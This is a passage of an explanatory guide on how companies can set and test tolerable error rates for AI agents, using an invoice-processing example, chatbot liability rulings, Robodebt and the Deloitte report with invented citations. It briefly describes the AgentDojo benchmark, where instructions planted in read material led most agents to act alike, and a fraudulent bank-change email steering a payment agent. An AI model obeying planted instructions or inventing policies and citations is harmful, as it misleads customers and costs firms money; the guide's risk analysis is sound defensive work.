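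DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a newer case from Germany, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose two managing directors are doctors and social media personalities. The company's chatbot had told visitors that the two were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation that sued, says the company's website never described them that way. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court banned the false claims and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

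The law firm DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, which would mean that taking reasonable care is no defence. *Moffatt* doesn't quite support this, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company with good test results might therefore have done better there. Neither case came from a high court, but the argument that the chatbot was a separate party failed in both. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars companies from using a similar defence, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

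Regulators take a similar view of agents that take actions as well as answer questions. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), covers agents that process refunds and holds the business responsible if its agent breaks the law. Under the US doctrine of apparent authority, a company can also be held to a promise made by someone it appeared to authorise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this doctrine to chatbots, on the grounds that a company's branding and official support page give customers good reason to rely on them.

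A wrong answer can also reach people who never asked the question. In April 2025 the support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, told users that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule, but users shared the answer online, and some said they were cancelling before the company corrected it.

### Analysis

Errors in a finished document can survive because the page looks orderly and readers seldom redo the work. The *Moffatt* decision contains two such errors. Moffatt's tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36. It also added up the discounted fare to Toronto as C$474.23, when its own figures come to C$464.23. By the tribunal's method, Moffatt should have received C$670.88, which is C$20 more than it awarded. The tribunal also changed Moffatt's own subtraction, which had been right.

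Such errors can reach a government through a consultant's report. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The department learned of errors in the report seven weeks later from a journalist whom an academic had alerted, according to letters it later released (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

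Deloitte's report cited two books that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article about the conditions attached to benefits, and cited that article to support a point about software design. CFO Dive adds that the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte told the government that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

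Deloitte refunded the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of a contract originally worth around A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. This may well be true, since the errors it acknowledged were in the citations and one case summary. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that reached this conclusion, and readers of the original report could not tell which statements rested on real sources. The refund also doesn't measure the harm that a wrong finding could have done. If the report had wrongly cleared a faulty system, people on welfare would have received undeserved penalties.

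In Workiva's August 2026 survey, *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that reached outside audiences or board members, which suggests that such errors are fairly common. The survey covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed.

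Workiva sells software for preparing and auditing company reports, so it benefits if executives worry about AI errors. The 26% is a share of executives, not an error rate, so an executive whose company published one wrong figure in a thousand reports counts the same as one whose company published dozens. The question also covers only errors that an audit found, and outsiders may find others. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 47% of the investors in the same survey actively look for AI errors in company disclosures.

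### When every copy makes the same mistake

A process with a low average error rate can still have a small chance of a very large failure. Suppose a tax rule changes for 500 of the invoice company's invoices. Ten clerks process 50 each, and each clerk has an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding the new rule. On average, 25 invoices will be wrong. There is a 60% chance that every clerk gets the rule right, and practically no chance that all ten get it wrong.

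Suppose ten copies of one agent do the work from the same instructions, and the agent also has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The average is still 25 wrong invoices, but there is a 5% chance that all 500 are wrong and a 95% chance that none are. With the clerks, the company could practically ignore the risk of getting all 500 wrong.

An agent's mistake is harder to notice than a clerk's. If one clerk misunderstands a rule, that clerk's invoices will differ from everyone else's. If ten copies of an agent share the misunderstanding, their invoices will match, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. In practice the difference is smaller, because clerks trained by the same person can share a mistake, and an agent may act differently when it repeats a task.

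Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments that began in 2015, repeated one mistake on a national scale. It relied on a fixed rule rather than AI. *Amato*, the legal case that Deloitte's report summarised wrongly, challenged one of the scheme's debts.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income for the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. A person might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost their job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they were claiming. They received a debt notice unless they could produce old payslips to disprove it.

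Robodebt's software did the division correctly every time, so a test of its arithmetic would have found no errors. The method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings all year, but it fails for those with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits. Before Robodebt, staff often asked employers for pay records when the figures didn't match, and some staff would have noticed that the person had stopped working.

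In the *Amato* case in November 2019, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement with other recipients in 2021, the judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. Refunds could not undo all the harm. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

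An AI agent could repeat a mistake in the same way if its instructions contain a wrong rule or if the model consistently misreads a correct one. A misreading may be harder to trace than Robodebt's averaging, because nobody has written the wrong rule down.

### Permitted actions that add up

Copies of an agent can also do damage without breaking any rule. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at one company. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it could buy. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in a day.

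The simulation measured risk as the part of each purchase that the company could not recover. The company could recover 75% on average, so a $20,000 order added $5,000 to the total at risk. The agents rarely bought anything in quiet periods, but when a price alert went out to all of them at once, each agent briefly became 100 times as likely to place an order.

Every order was within its agent's own limits, but in all 300 runs the agents together exceeded the company's limit, by an average of 2.4 times. Ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but 200 exceeded it by 9.7 times and 1,000 by 48 times, putting about $12 million at risk.

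The 48 overstates the danger because the limit stayed at $250,000 while 1,000 agents bought 20 times as much as 50, which by itself turns 2.4 into 48. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would presumably accept more risk than one with 50. The more useful result is that limits on each agent did not protect the company even with 50 agents, because none of those limits depended on what the other agents were buying.

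Mohammadi's remedy is a shared account that adds up the risk of all the agents' purchases and rejects any order that would take the total over the limit. To be cautious, it counted 52% of each order's value as lost, although the average loss was 25%. The company stayed within its limit in every run. Halting purchases only after losses appeared was less effective. When the losses took as long to appear as the burst of buying lasted, the company ended up at 2.2 times its limit, because nobody could take back the orders.

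The shared account has drawbacks. It let through only 14% of the orders that followed the price alert, and once it was full, ordinary purchases had to wait too. The account also depends on a good estimate of the losses. When the event that triggered the buying also cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs.

Mohammadi tested the simulation's assumption that agents react alike on 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. Agents facing the same task tended to take the same outside action, such as a payment or a refund. In AgentDojo, researchers plant instructions in material that agents read, as an attacker might. On average, a planted instruction led 84% of the agents that read it to take the same action, even though their tasks differed.

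For the invoice company, the planted instruction could be a line in an email that says a supplier has changed its bank account. Suppose the agent acts on 20 such emails in a day and schedules a $5,000 payment for each. A limit of $10,000 per payment would stop none of them, and the company would lose $100,000. A limit of $25,000 a day on all payments to recently changed accounts would stop the agent after five payments, and a clerk could check the rest.

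### A severity scale for clerical work

The invoice company can sort its errors into five levels by how much harm each would do if nobody caught it. The costs are illustrative, and a larger company would need higher boundaries between levels.

| Level | Harm if nobody catches the error | Example | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under $10, and nobody relies on the entry | The agent writes "stationary" for "stationery" in a memo line | $2 |
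| 2. Minor | $10 to $100, and the company can put it right in its own records | The agent codes a standing desk to the wrong account, and an accountant spends half an hour on it at the end of the year | $50 |
| 3. Moderate | $100 to $1,000, or an outsider suffers harm that the company can make good | The agent skips an invoice, and the supplier charges a late fee | $150 |
| 4. Serious | $1,000 to $10,000, or harm that the company cannot undo | The agent pays one invoice into the wrong bank account | $5,000 |
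| 5. Severe | Over $10,000, or lasting harm to many people | The agent saves the wrong bank account in a supplier's record, and a $5,000 payment goes astray every month for a year | $60,000 |

Each level covers costs about ten times as high as the level before, so the levels separate serious errors from trivial ones far more than Rabanser and colleagues' weights do.

The company should count losses to customers and suppliers as well as its own. Otherwise, mistakes that outsiders pay for will look harmless. Moffatt's lost discount would be a level 3 error on this scale, but it would have cost Air Canada nothing if Moffatt had given up trying to recover it.

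An error shouldn't get a lower level because it happened to do little harm. If the agent enters the wrong bank account and the payment bounces because the account has closed, the company loses only a few minutes of a clerk's time. The mistake still belongs at level 4 because the next wrong account may be open.

Errors with a shared cause need two ratings, one for each error and one for the cause. If an update makes the agent code 500 furniture invoices to the wrong account, each error is level 2, but at $50 each they cost $25,000 together, so the faulty update should be rated level 5.

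## How to derive a tolerable error rate

The severity scale ranks the invoice company's errors by harm, but the company still has to decide how often it will accept each kind. It could match its clerks' error rate, allow as many errors as the agent's savings can pay for, calculate a rate from the number of losses it can accept in a year, or borrow a limit from another field. These methods give very different limits for the same invoices. HRA can help estimate the clerks' error rate and the effect of checks, but the company has to judge how many losses are too many.

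Unless stated otherwise, the limits below apply to the residual error rate, and the company's figures are illustrative.

### Match the human baseline

If the company wants the agent to match its clerks, it samples invoices the clerks processed with their usual checks. An accountant marks the sample against a single set of answers and sorts the errors by type. The clerks' error rate for each type becomes the agent's limit for that type.

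Sorting by type matters because equal overall rates can hide worse errors. Suppose the clerks and the agent each leave 300 errors in a month's 10,000 invoices, all on different invoices:

| Error | Cost of each | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt memo line | $2 | 200 | 250 |
| Cost coded to the wrong account | $50 | 90 | 40 |
| Skipped invoice and late fee | $150 | 9 | 0 |
| Payment to the wrong account | $5,000 | 1 | 10 |
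| All errors | | 300 | 300 |
| Total cost | | $11,250 | $52,500 |

Both get 3% of invoices wrong, but the agent's errors cost nearly five times as much. Limits by error type would be 2% for memo lines, 0.9% for coding, 0.09% for skipped invoices and 0.01% for payments to the wrong account. The agent exceeds the limits for memo lines and payments, but only the payment errors matter much.

This method is easy to explain, and it asks the company to accept only errors that it already tolerates. But the company may not have a baseline error rate. Published rates are a poor substitute because they vary widely between workplaces, and a human reliability analysis (HRA) estimate can be off by a factor of ten.

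Rare errors, such as payments to the wrong account, are especially hard to measure because a sample will probably contain none. The company could look through its records of stray payments instead, but those include only the ones that somebody noticed.

The baseline error rate may also be too high. An agency that set its limit at the 46% error rate from TIGTA's visits to IRS walk-in offices would approve an agent that misinforms nearly half the people it helps. In other cases the baseline is too strict because it leaves out cost. An agent that makes slightly more coding errors than the clerks may still be a good choice if it costs a third as much.

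### Break even

An agent is worth using if its running costs and the cost of its errors add up to no more than the same two costs for clerks. Rearranging this gives:

allowed extra error rate = saving per item / cost per surviving error

Suppose processing and checking an invoice costs $3 by hand and $1 with the agent, a saving of $2. If each error that gets past checking costs $100, the agent's rate of such errors can be up to 2 percentage points higher than the clerks' before the extra errors cancel the saving. At $5,000 per error, the limit is 0.04 points, or four extra errors in 10,000 invoices.

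The company can't use both allowances at once, because each would use up the whole saving. When errors differ in cost, it is simpler to treat the monthly saving of $20,000 as a budget for the extra cost of the agent's errors. The agent in the table exceeds this budget, since its errors cost $41,250 a month more than the clerks'. If it sent five payments to the wrong account instead of ten, its errors would cost $16,250 more than the clerks', and the company would come out $3,750 ahead, but with six the company would lose money.

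At the break-even point, the company gains nothing from the agent. If it wants to keep half of the saving, it can accept only three stray payments a month.

Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, published a similar formula for choosing between an agent and a chat assistant. The agent is the better choice if:

R(agent) ≥ R(chat) + K / C

R is the share of tasks that succeed, K is the agent's extra cost per task, and C is the average cost of a failure. If the agent is cheaper than the alternative, K is negative, and the agent can be less reliable and still break even. With K at −$2 and C at $100, the break-even formula gives a required reliability 2 percentage points below the alternative's.

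When the cost of a failure is uncertain, Alpay and Alpay recommend using a low estimate. This is cautious if the agent costs more than the alternative, because a low estimate then raises the required reliability, but it lowers the required reliability of a cheaper agent. If an invoice error costs between $50 and $200, the low estimate allows 4 extra percentage points of error and the high estimate only 1, so the invoice company should use the high one.

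The same reasoning works for single decisions. In a formula that Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose, a decision has one cost if the agent makes it and a higher cost if a person does, and each of the agent's mistakes adds a penalty. It follows that the agent should decide alone only if its chance of error is below:

(cost of a person's decision − cost of the agent's decision) / penalty for an error

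If a clerk's decision costs $1 more than the agent's and the clerk is always right, the agent's highest tolerable error rate is 1% when an error costs $100 and 0.02% when an error costs $5,000.

Pal and Bhattacharya applied their framework to a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchases, from order to payment. About 12.5% of the steps involved a combination of situation and action that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. For those combinations, the company's history can't show whether an error rate is below 0.02%, because even 1,000 cases without a mistake are consistent with a rate of 0.3%. They also counted their simulated agent as correct whenever it did what the staff had done next, even if the staff had made a mistake.

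Break-even limits are only as accurate as the cost estimates behind them. They also weigh the company's savings against losses that may fall on other people. If the agent became 50 cents cheaper per invoice, the budget would allow one more stray payment a month, although each one would harm the supplier as much as before.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) defines risk-adjusted deployment efficiency as the value of a system's correct results minus the cost of running it, retrying, reviewing its work and dealing with failures that have a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. It sets a maximum probability for each severe harm, such as a serious clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, instead of pricing it. A system that exceeds any of these limits is unacceptable no matter how much it saves.

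Abbas and colleagues argue that adding a severity score to a cost in dollars produces a number with no meaningful unit. They also allow a cap on failures that have a dollar cost. The invoice company could therefore assign dollar costs to memo-line and coding errors and cap how often payments go to the wrong account.

This division is sensible, but *RADE* gives no numbers for the caps, only descriptions such as "very low" for irreversible actions and "extremely low" for severe clinical errors.

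### Work down from a risk target

One way to put a number on such a cap is to start from the harm and work backwards:

1. Name the event to limit, here a payment that the company can't recover.
2. Decide how many the company can accept in a year, say one.
3. Divide by the year's opportunities. One in 120,000 invoices is 8.3 in a million.
4. Divide by the share of errors that the checks miss. If approval stops 90%, the agent may cause 83 in a million.
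5. Share that allowance among the steps that can cause the event.

If every payment to the wrong account is lost, the agent may make ten such errors a year before approval, and only one may remain after all checks. The agent in the table leaves ten a month after all checks, which is 120 times that limit. Two more independent checks that each caught 90% of the remaining errors would still leave 1.2 a year.

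The result depends heavily on step 4, where HRA is useful. If the approver tends to accept whatever the agent has written, THERP's formula for high dependence raises the chance of missing an error from 10% to 55%. The agent's allowed error rate then falls from 83 in a million to 15 in a million, or fewer than two errors a year.

Step 5 can show that a design won't work. A payment can go astray because the agent misreads the bank account number, picks the wrong supplier or schedules the payment incorrectly. If the company allows 40, 30 and 13 errors per million for these respectively, the limit for misreading the account number is about one-seventieth of the 0.29% error rate of a person typing a field. The company would do better to have software pay only accounts it has already verified than to count on finding an agent that reads this accurately.

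Engineers who design safety equipment use much the same procedure. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, starts from how often an accident would happen without protection and how often people can tolerate it. The gap determines how reliable the protection has to be, on a scale of four "safety integrity levels". For protection that works continuously, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and the highest requires less than one in 100 million hours (more than 11,000 years).

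A limit of one lost payment a year is about eleven times looser than the standard's lowest level, which is reasonable because the standard mainly covers accidents that injure people. The invoice company should use the standard's procedure but not its levels. The standard is also less help with software. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, so the standard mostly prescribes development methods for each level. An agent has no complete design to inspect, so the company has to measure how often the agent fails.

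UK safety law goes further than a fixed limit by requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, the UK regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the employer has to show that the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

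Suppose the invoice company has met its limit of one lost payment a year, worth $5,000, and a service that confirms bank accounts would prevent 90% of the remaining loss. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would justify paying up to $4,500 a year for the service. Under ALARP, the company should pay more than that. The law doesn't fix a ratio, but a threshold of three times the benefit would mean paying up to $13,500 a year.

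The ALARP principle, which calls for keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", exists to protect people's health and safety, and a company doesn't have the same duty to protect its own money. The principle makes more sense for errors that harm outsiders, such as a customer who loses a benefit or a small supplier who goes unpaid.

The weakness of working down from a target is that no calculation produces the target, in this case one stray payment a year. The finance director can consider how large a loss the company could absorb, what its insurance covers and how suppliers would react, but must still make a judgement. Strict targets are also hard to test. To show that the agent causes fewer than 83 stray payments per million invoices, the company would need about 36,000 invoices without one.

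### Borrow an existing tolerance

Other fields have set limits for similar work. A company that borrows one has to check what the limit counts and what happens when someone exceeds it, then convert it to its own unit. The table does this for the invoice company, assuming invoices average $5,000 and total $50 million a month.

| Field | Limit | What it would allow in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Audit tests of controls | 5% of items | 500 payments without evidence of approval |
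| Materiality in US government audits | 3% of a benchmark, here spending | $1.5 million, or 300 payments |
| Acceptance sampling of goods | 2.5% of items | 250 wrong invoices |
| Clinical trial data, all fields | 50 per 10,000 fields | 500 wrong fields |
| Clinical trial data, critical fields | At most 10 per 10,000 fields | 10 wrong bank accounts |
| US food assistance | 6% of money paid | $3 million, or 600 payments |

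Several of these look absurd as limits on stray payments, because they serve other purposes.

Auditing's "tolerable rate" sounds closest to what the company needs. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator for company auditors, covers tests of controls, such as whether someone approved each payment. An auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control might tolerate deviations in 5% of cases or fewer, while one who plans other tests might tolerate 10% or more.

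A deviation isn't necessarily an error, because a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. Auditors following the standard therefore expect wrong entries to be rarer than deviations. An auditor who finds too many deviations can also do more testing before signing the accounts, whereas the invoice company can't recover a lost payment by checking more afterwards.

For the accounts themselves, auditors ask whether errors are material. The audit manual of GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, gives an example materiality threshold of 3% of a benchmark such as total assets or gross cost. At the invoice company that would be $18 million a year, or 3,600 payments to the wrong account.

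The manual also nets errors against each other where they affect the benchmark directly. In its example, misstatements of $10 and $50 in one direction and $40 in the other come to $20. Netting is right for judging a total, but two suppliers paid the wrong amounts aren't better off because the errors cancel out. An agent's error limit should therefore apply to the total size of its errors, regardless of direction.

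Acceptance sampling comes from manufacturing. A buyer inspects a sample from each delivery and rejects the whole delivery if the sample has too many defects. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality limit, commonly 2.5% for major defects and 4% for minor ones in consumer goods, with no critical defects allowed. Under the usual plan in ISO 2859, the international standard, a buyer with a 2.5% limit checks 200 of 10,000 items and accepts the delivery if the sample has no more than ten defects.

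If the invoice company used this plan, a month with errors in 2.5% of invoices would pass about 99% of the time. A month with errors in 5% would still pass about 58% of the time, so the plan does not cap errors at 2.5%. Manufacturers can also pull a bad batch before it reaches customers, so the method suits invoices that the company holds until someone has checked the sample, but not payments that go out immediately.

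Clinical research offers the closest comparison for reading data fields. *Measuring Data Quality*, a chapter in the good-practice guide of the Society for Clinical Data Management, reports that US federal rules set no minimum quality for trial data, so organisations choose their own standards. Common limits per 10,000 fields are 50 errors overall, 0 to 10 for critical fields and 20 to 100 for the rest.

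By Garza and colleagues' figures, ordinary typing meets the overall limit, but abstraction from medical records has an error rate about 13 times the limit. The chapter doesn't explain why the limit should be 50 per 10,000. The separate limit for critical fields is a good idea for invoices, though 10 per 10,000 would allow 120 wrong bank accounts a year.

A company that adopts someone else's limit on errors per field also has to adopt the counting rules that go with it. In the chapter's example, counting the fields that the software fills in automatically halves the measured error rate.

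For analysis, the chapter's definition of quality is more useful than its numbers. Under that definition, data are good enough if they support the same conclusions as error-free data. A company could apply this to a report by correcting each error a checker finds and seeing whether the recommendation changes. It could tolerate some errors that don't change the recommendation, but none that do.

### When the tolerance has a penalty

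The US food-assistance programme, SNAP, ties money to its error rate. No Kid Hungry (2026), a campaign against child hunger, explains that the rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits, so it is measured in dollars, like the unemployment figures. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) put the national rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, against the 6% threshold set by Congress.

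Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits, in most cases from October 2027. According to Brookings, a state's share will be 5% at an error rate of 6%, 10% at 8%, and 15% at 10% or above. At 2025 error rates, nine states would pay nothing because they are below 6%, and 35 might have to pay a share.

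The remaining six states and Washington, DC, would pay nothing in the first year because the law gives a delay to states with error rates above about 13.3%. Alaska's rate, for example, was over 23%, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). A state with a 13% error rate would therefore pay 15% of its benefits that year, while a state with a 14% rate would pay none.

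The steps also make a state's bill jump at each threshold. A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits would owe $100 million with an error rate of 9.9% and $150 million with 10%. States estimate the rate from a sample of cases, so chance can put a state on either side of a threshold. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that states' shares will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone.

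A company that fines its vendor for errors would face the same problem. Suppose the contract sets a limit of 1%, the company checks 500 invoices a month, and the agent's true error rate is 0.8%. The sample's error rate will exceed 1% in about one month in five, and the company will fine the vendor even though the agent's true rate is within the limit.

An older SNAP penalty, which still applies, handles chance better. A state owes money only if, for two years in a row, there is a 95% probability that its error rate is more than 105% of the national average. But the penalty compares states with each other, so if they all got worse together, none would owe anything.

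A farm bill that congressional leaders released on 6 December 2026 would delay the new cost-sharing by two years (Henderson 2026, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*). Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026) reports that many people had been pushing for more time. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Turman 2026) opposes any delay, arguing that it would let states with high error rates keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers.

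The 6% is a poor limit for an agent because, like the unemployment figures, it includes claimants' mistakes. In a survey that OPB cites, recipients and agencies seemed to cause roughly equal shares of the errors.

### Failure budgets for AI

Some recent proposals offer ready-made limits for AI systems. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sets "failure budgets" per 1,000 requests:

| Type of use | Failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Examples |
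|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service chatbots |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Internal search, summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Prototypes |

Each failure uses up part of the error budget, from 0.5 points for a low-severity failure to 3 for a critical one. Six low-severity failures therefore count as much as one critical failure, which is much too lenient for payments. The invoice company could accept three stray payments a month if it classified its agent as decision-critical, which carries a monthly budget of ten points, and 66 if it classified the agent as an internal tool.

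Bajaj's numbers have no empirical basis. The paper presents the limit of 1 per 1,000 as consistent with the Basel rules for banks, but cites an EU regulation on financial firms' digital resilience. It also analyses 50 incidents, 14 of them synthetic, but uses them to test a classification of failures. The incidents can't show how often systems fail, because nobody counted the successful requests.

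The paper's example also has an arithmetic error. In it, a credit system has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, which is five points, or 0.05 points per 1,000 requests. That is 5% of the budget, but the paper reports 50% and a warning.

Even so, it is sensible to set limits by use and before choosing a model, as Bajaj recommends. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, show how to use such a limit from day to day. They borrow the "error budget" from the engineers who keep large websites running:

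error budget = (1 − target success rate) × number of decisions

The invoice company first has to choose a target. If it chooses 98% for coding costs, its agent has a budget of 200 coding errors a month. As the agent uses up the budget, people review more of its work. If it has made 180 errors by the 20th, for example, clerks could approve all its coding for the rest of the month.

Some official frameworks deliberately don't specify a tolerable error rate. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that decide on credit or public benefits, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which providers must declare, but it gives no percentage. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary and leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance.

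A company should still ask its own regulator and insurer, since either may have conditions that matter more than a general framework. Some crime insurance policies, for example, cover a fraudulent transfer only if staff confirmed the new bank details by phone. An agent that skips the call could leave the company uninsured, however low its error rate.

### Choosing among the limits

For payments to the wrong account, the four methods give limits that differ by a factor of 120:

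| Method | Limit after all checks, per million invoices | Stray payments |
|---|---|---|
| Match the clerks | 100 | 1 a month |
| Break even | 500 | 5 a month |
| Work down from a risk target | 8.3 | 1 a year |
| Borrow the upper limit for critical clinical fields | 1,000 | 10 a month |

The company should take its limit from the risk target rather than average these figures, because a stray payment is serious, hard to reverse and partly someone else's loss. The clerks send 12 payments a year to the wrong account, so this limit requires the agent and its checks to do 12 times better than the staff. The company should expect that to cost money. It may also want to apply the new checks to the clerks.

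For coding errors, break-even is a better guide. Each error costs $50 and can be corrected, so it makes sense to trade some accuracy for the saving. If the company accepts coding errors on 2% of invoices, it will have 200 a month instead of the clerks' 90. The extra 110 errors would cost $5,500, about a quarter of the $20,000 saving. The agent in the earlier test miscoded 4% of invoices, so it would not meet the 2% limit.

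A monthly average error rate isn't enough to control repeated mistakes, since one faulty update can cost more than the agent saves in a month. The company could add a rule that stops the agent when the same coding mistake appears on 20 invoices.

The company should also recalculate the limits when the work changes. If it grows to 240,000 invoices a year and still accepts only one lost payment a year, the limit halves to 4.2 in a million, even though neither the agent nor the harm from a lost payment has changed.

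## How to test whether an agent meets the limit

The invoice company's limits allow coding errors to remain on at most 2% of invoices after all checks, and at most 8.3 invoices in a million to be paid to the wrong account. These limits are only useful if the company can find out whether an agent meets them. If it can't tell an agent that sends 8 payments in a million to the wrong account from one that sends 800, the payment limit can't help it choose between them.

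### How many clean cases a test needs

An agent with a true error rate of p gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The company wants a test long enough that an agent at the limit would probably make at least one mistake. If it accepts a 5% chance that such an agent gets through without one, it sets (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small rates, this is about 3 divided by p.

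| Limit | Cases needed, all correct | Time for the company to receive that many invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Nine days |
| 83 in a million (the agent, if approval stops 90% of stray payments) | About 36,000 | Three and a half months |
| 8.3 in a million (after all checks) | About 360,000 | Three years |

A shorter test can easily miss a problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of showing no failures on a 520-prompt safety test. But 520 prompts without a failure still show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.57%. Kaur recommends publishing that upper bound instead of reporting only that no failures occurred.

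A test that allows no failures also rejects many agents that meet the limit. If the limit is 1% and the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, the agent has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 cases right.

### When some cases fail

The company can decide in advance to allow a few failures in a larger sample. For a 1% limit, an agent can pass with up to one failure in 473 cases, two in 628 or five in 1,049. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes the 1,049-case test about 57% of the time.

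*CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying AI control systems, gives similar figures for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. To pass, a system can't fail any of 45 cases, but it can fail 50 of 1,202, or 4.2%. A larger test therefore allows a system to pass with a failure rate closer to the limit.

Suppose the company checks 1,000 invoices and finds 15 coding errors, or 1.5%. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.3%, so the company can't yet tell whether the agent meets the 2% limit. Xingyu Zhao (2026) gives a similar example for a customer-support system in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The system doesn't qualify because, although its estimated rate of serious failures is 1.8%, the upper bound is 2.9% and the limit is 2.5%.

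*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a method for testing agents whose behaviour varies between runs, in which the verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. Allowing an inconclusive verdict is better than forcing a decision, because the company can then test more cases.

A team should choose the number of cases before it looks at the results. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 tests and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the tests. A team that keeps testing until the result looks good may therefore be stopping on a lucky streak. In the same simulations, an interval designed for repeated checking contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of the tests, but it was wider.

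### Test cases that match the real work

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do. An operational profile is the mix of cases a system receives in actual use and how often each occurs.

Zhao distinguishes two kinds of testing. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, and it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in use, so it needs cases in their real proportions. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving test.

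The number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

The invoice agent gets 1% of ordinary invoices and 40% of awkward ones wrong. In use, 5% of invoices are awkward, so its overall error rate is just under 3%. If half of the test invoices are awkward, the measured error rate is 20.5%. The company can correct this by weighting the two rates by their real shares (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%).

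Weighting can't correct for cases that are missing from the test. If 2% of invoices are in German and the test has only English ones, the agent could score 100% and still get 200 invoices a month wrong. Last year's invoices are a good source of test cases, but the company should check whether it has since added suppliers, languages or formats.

It makes sense to debug first and then run the acceptance test on fresh invoices. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when to stop debugging, building on the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a kind not seen before. If five kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 test invoices, the chance that the next invoice fails in a new way is about 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%.

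Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every case and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. Someone still has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind, and a company that treats every coding error as one kind will stop testing too early.

### Cases that are not independent

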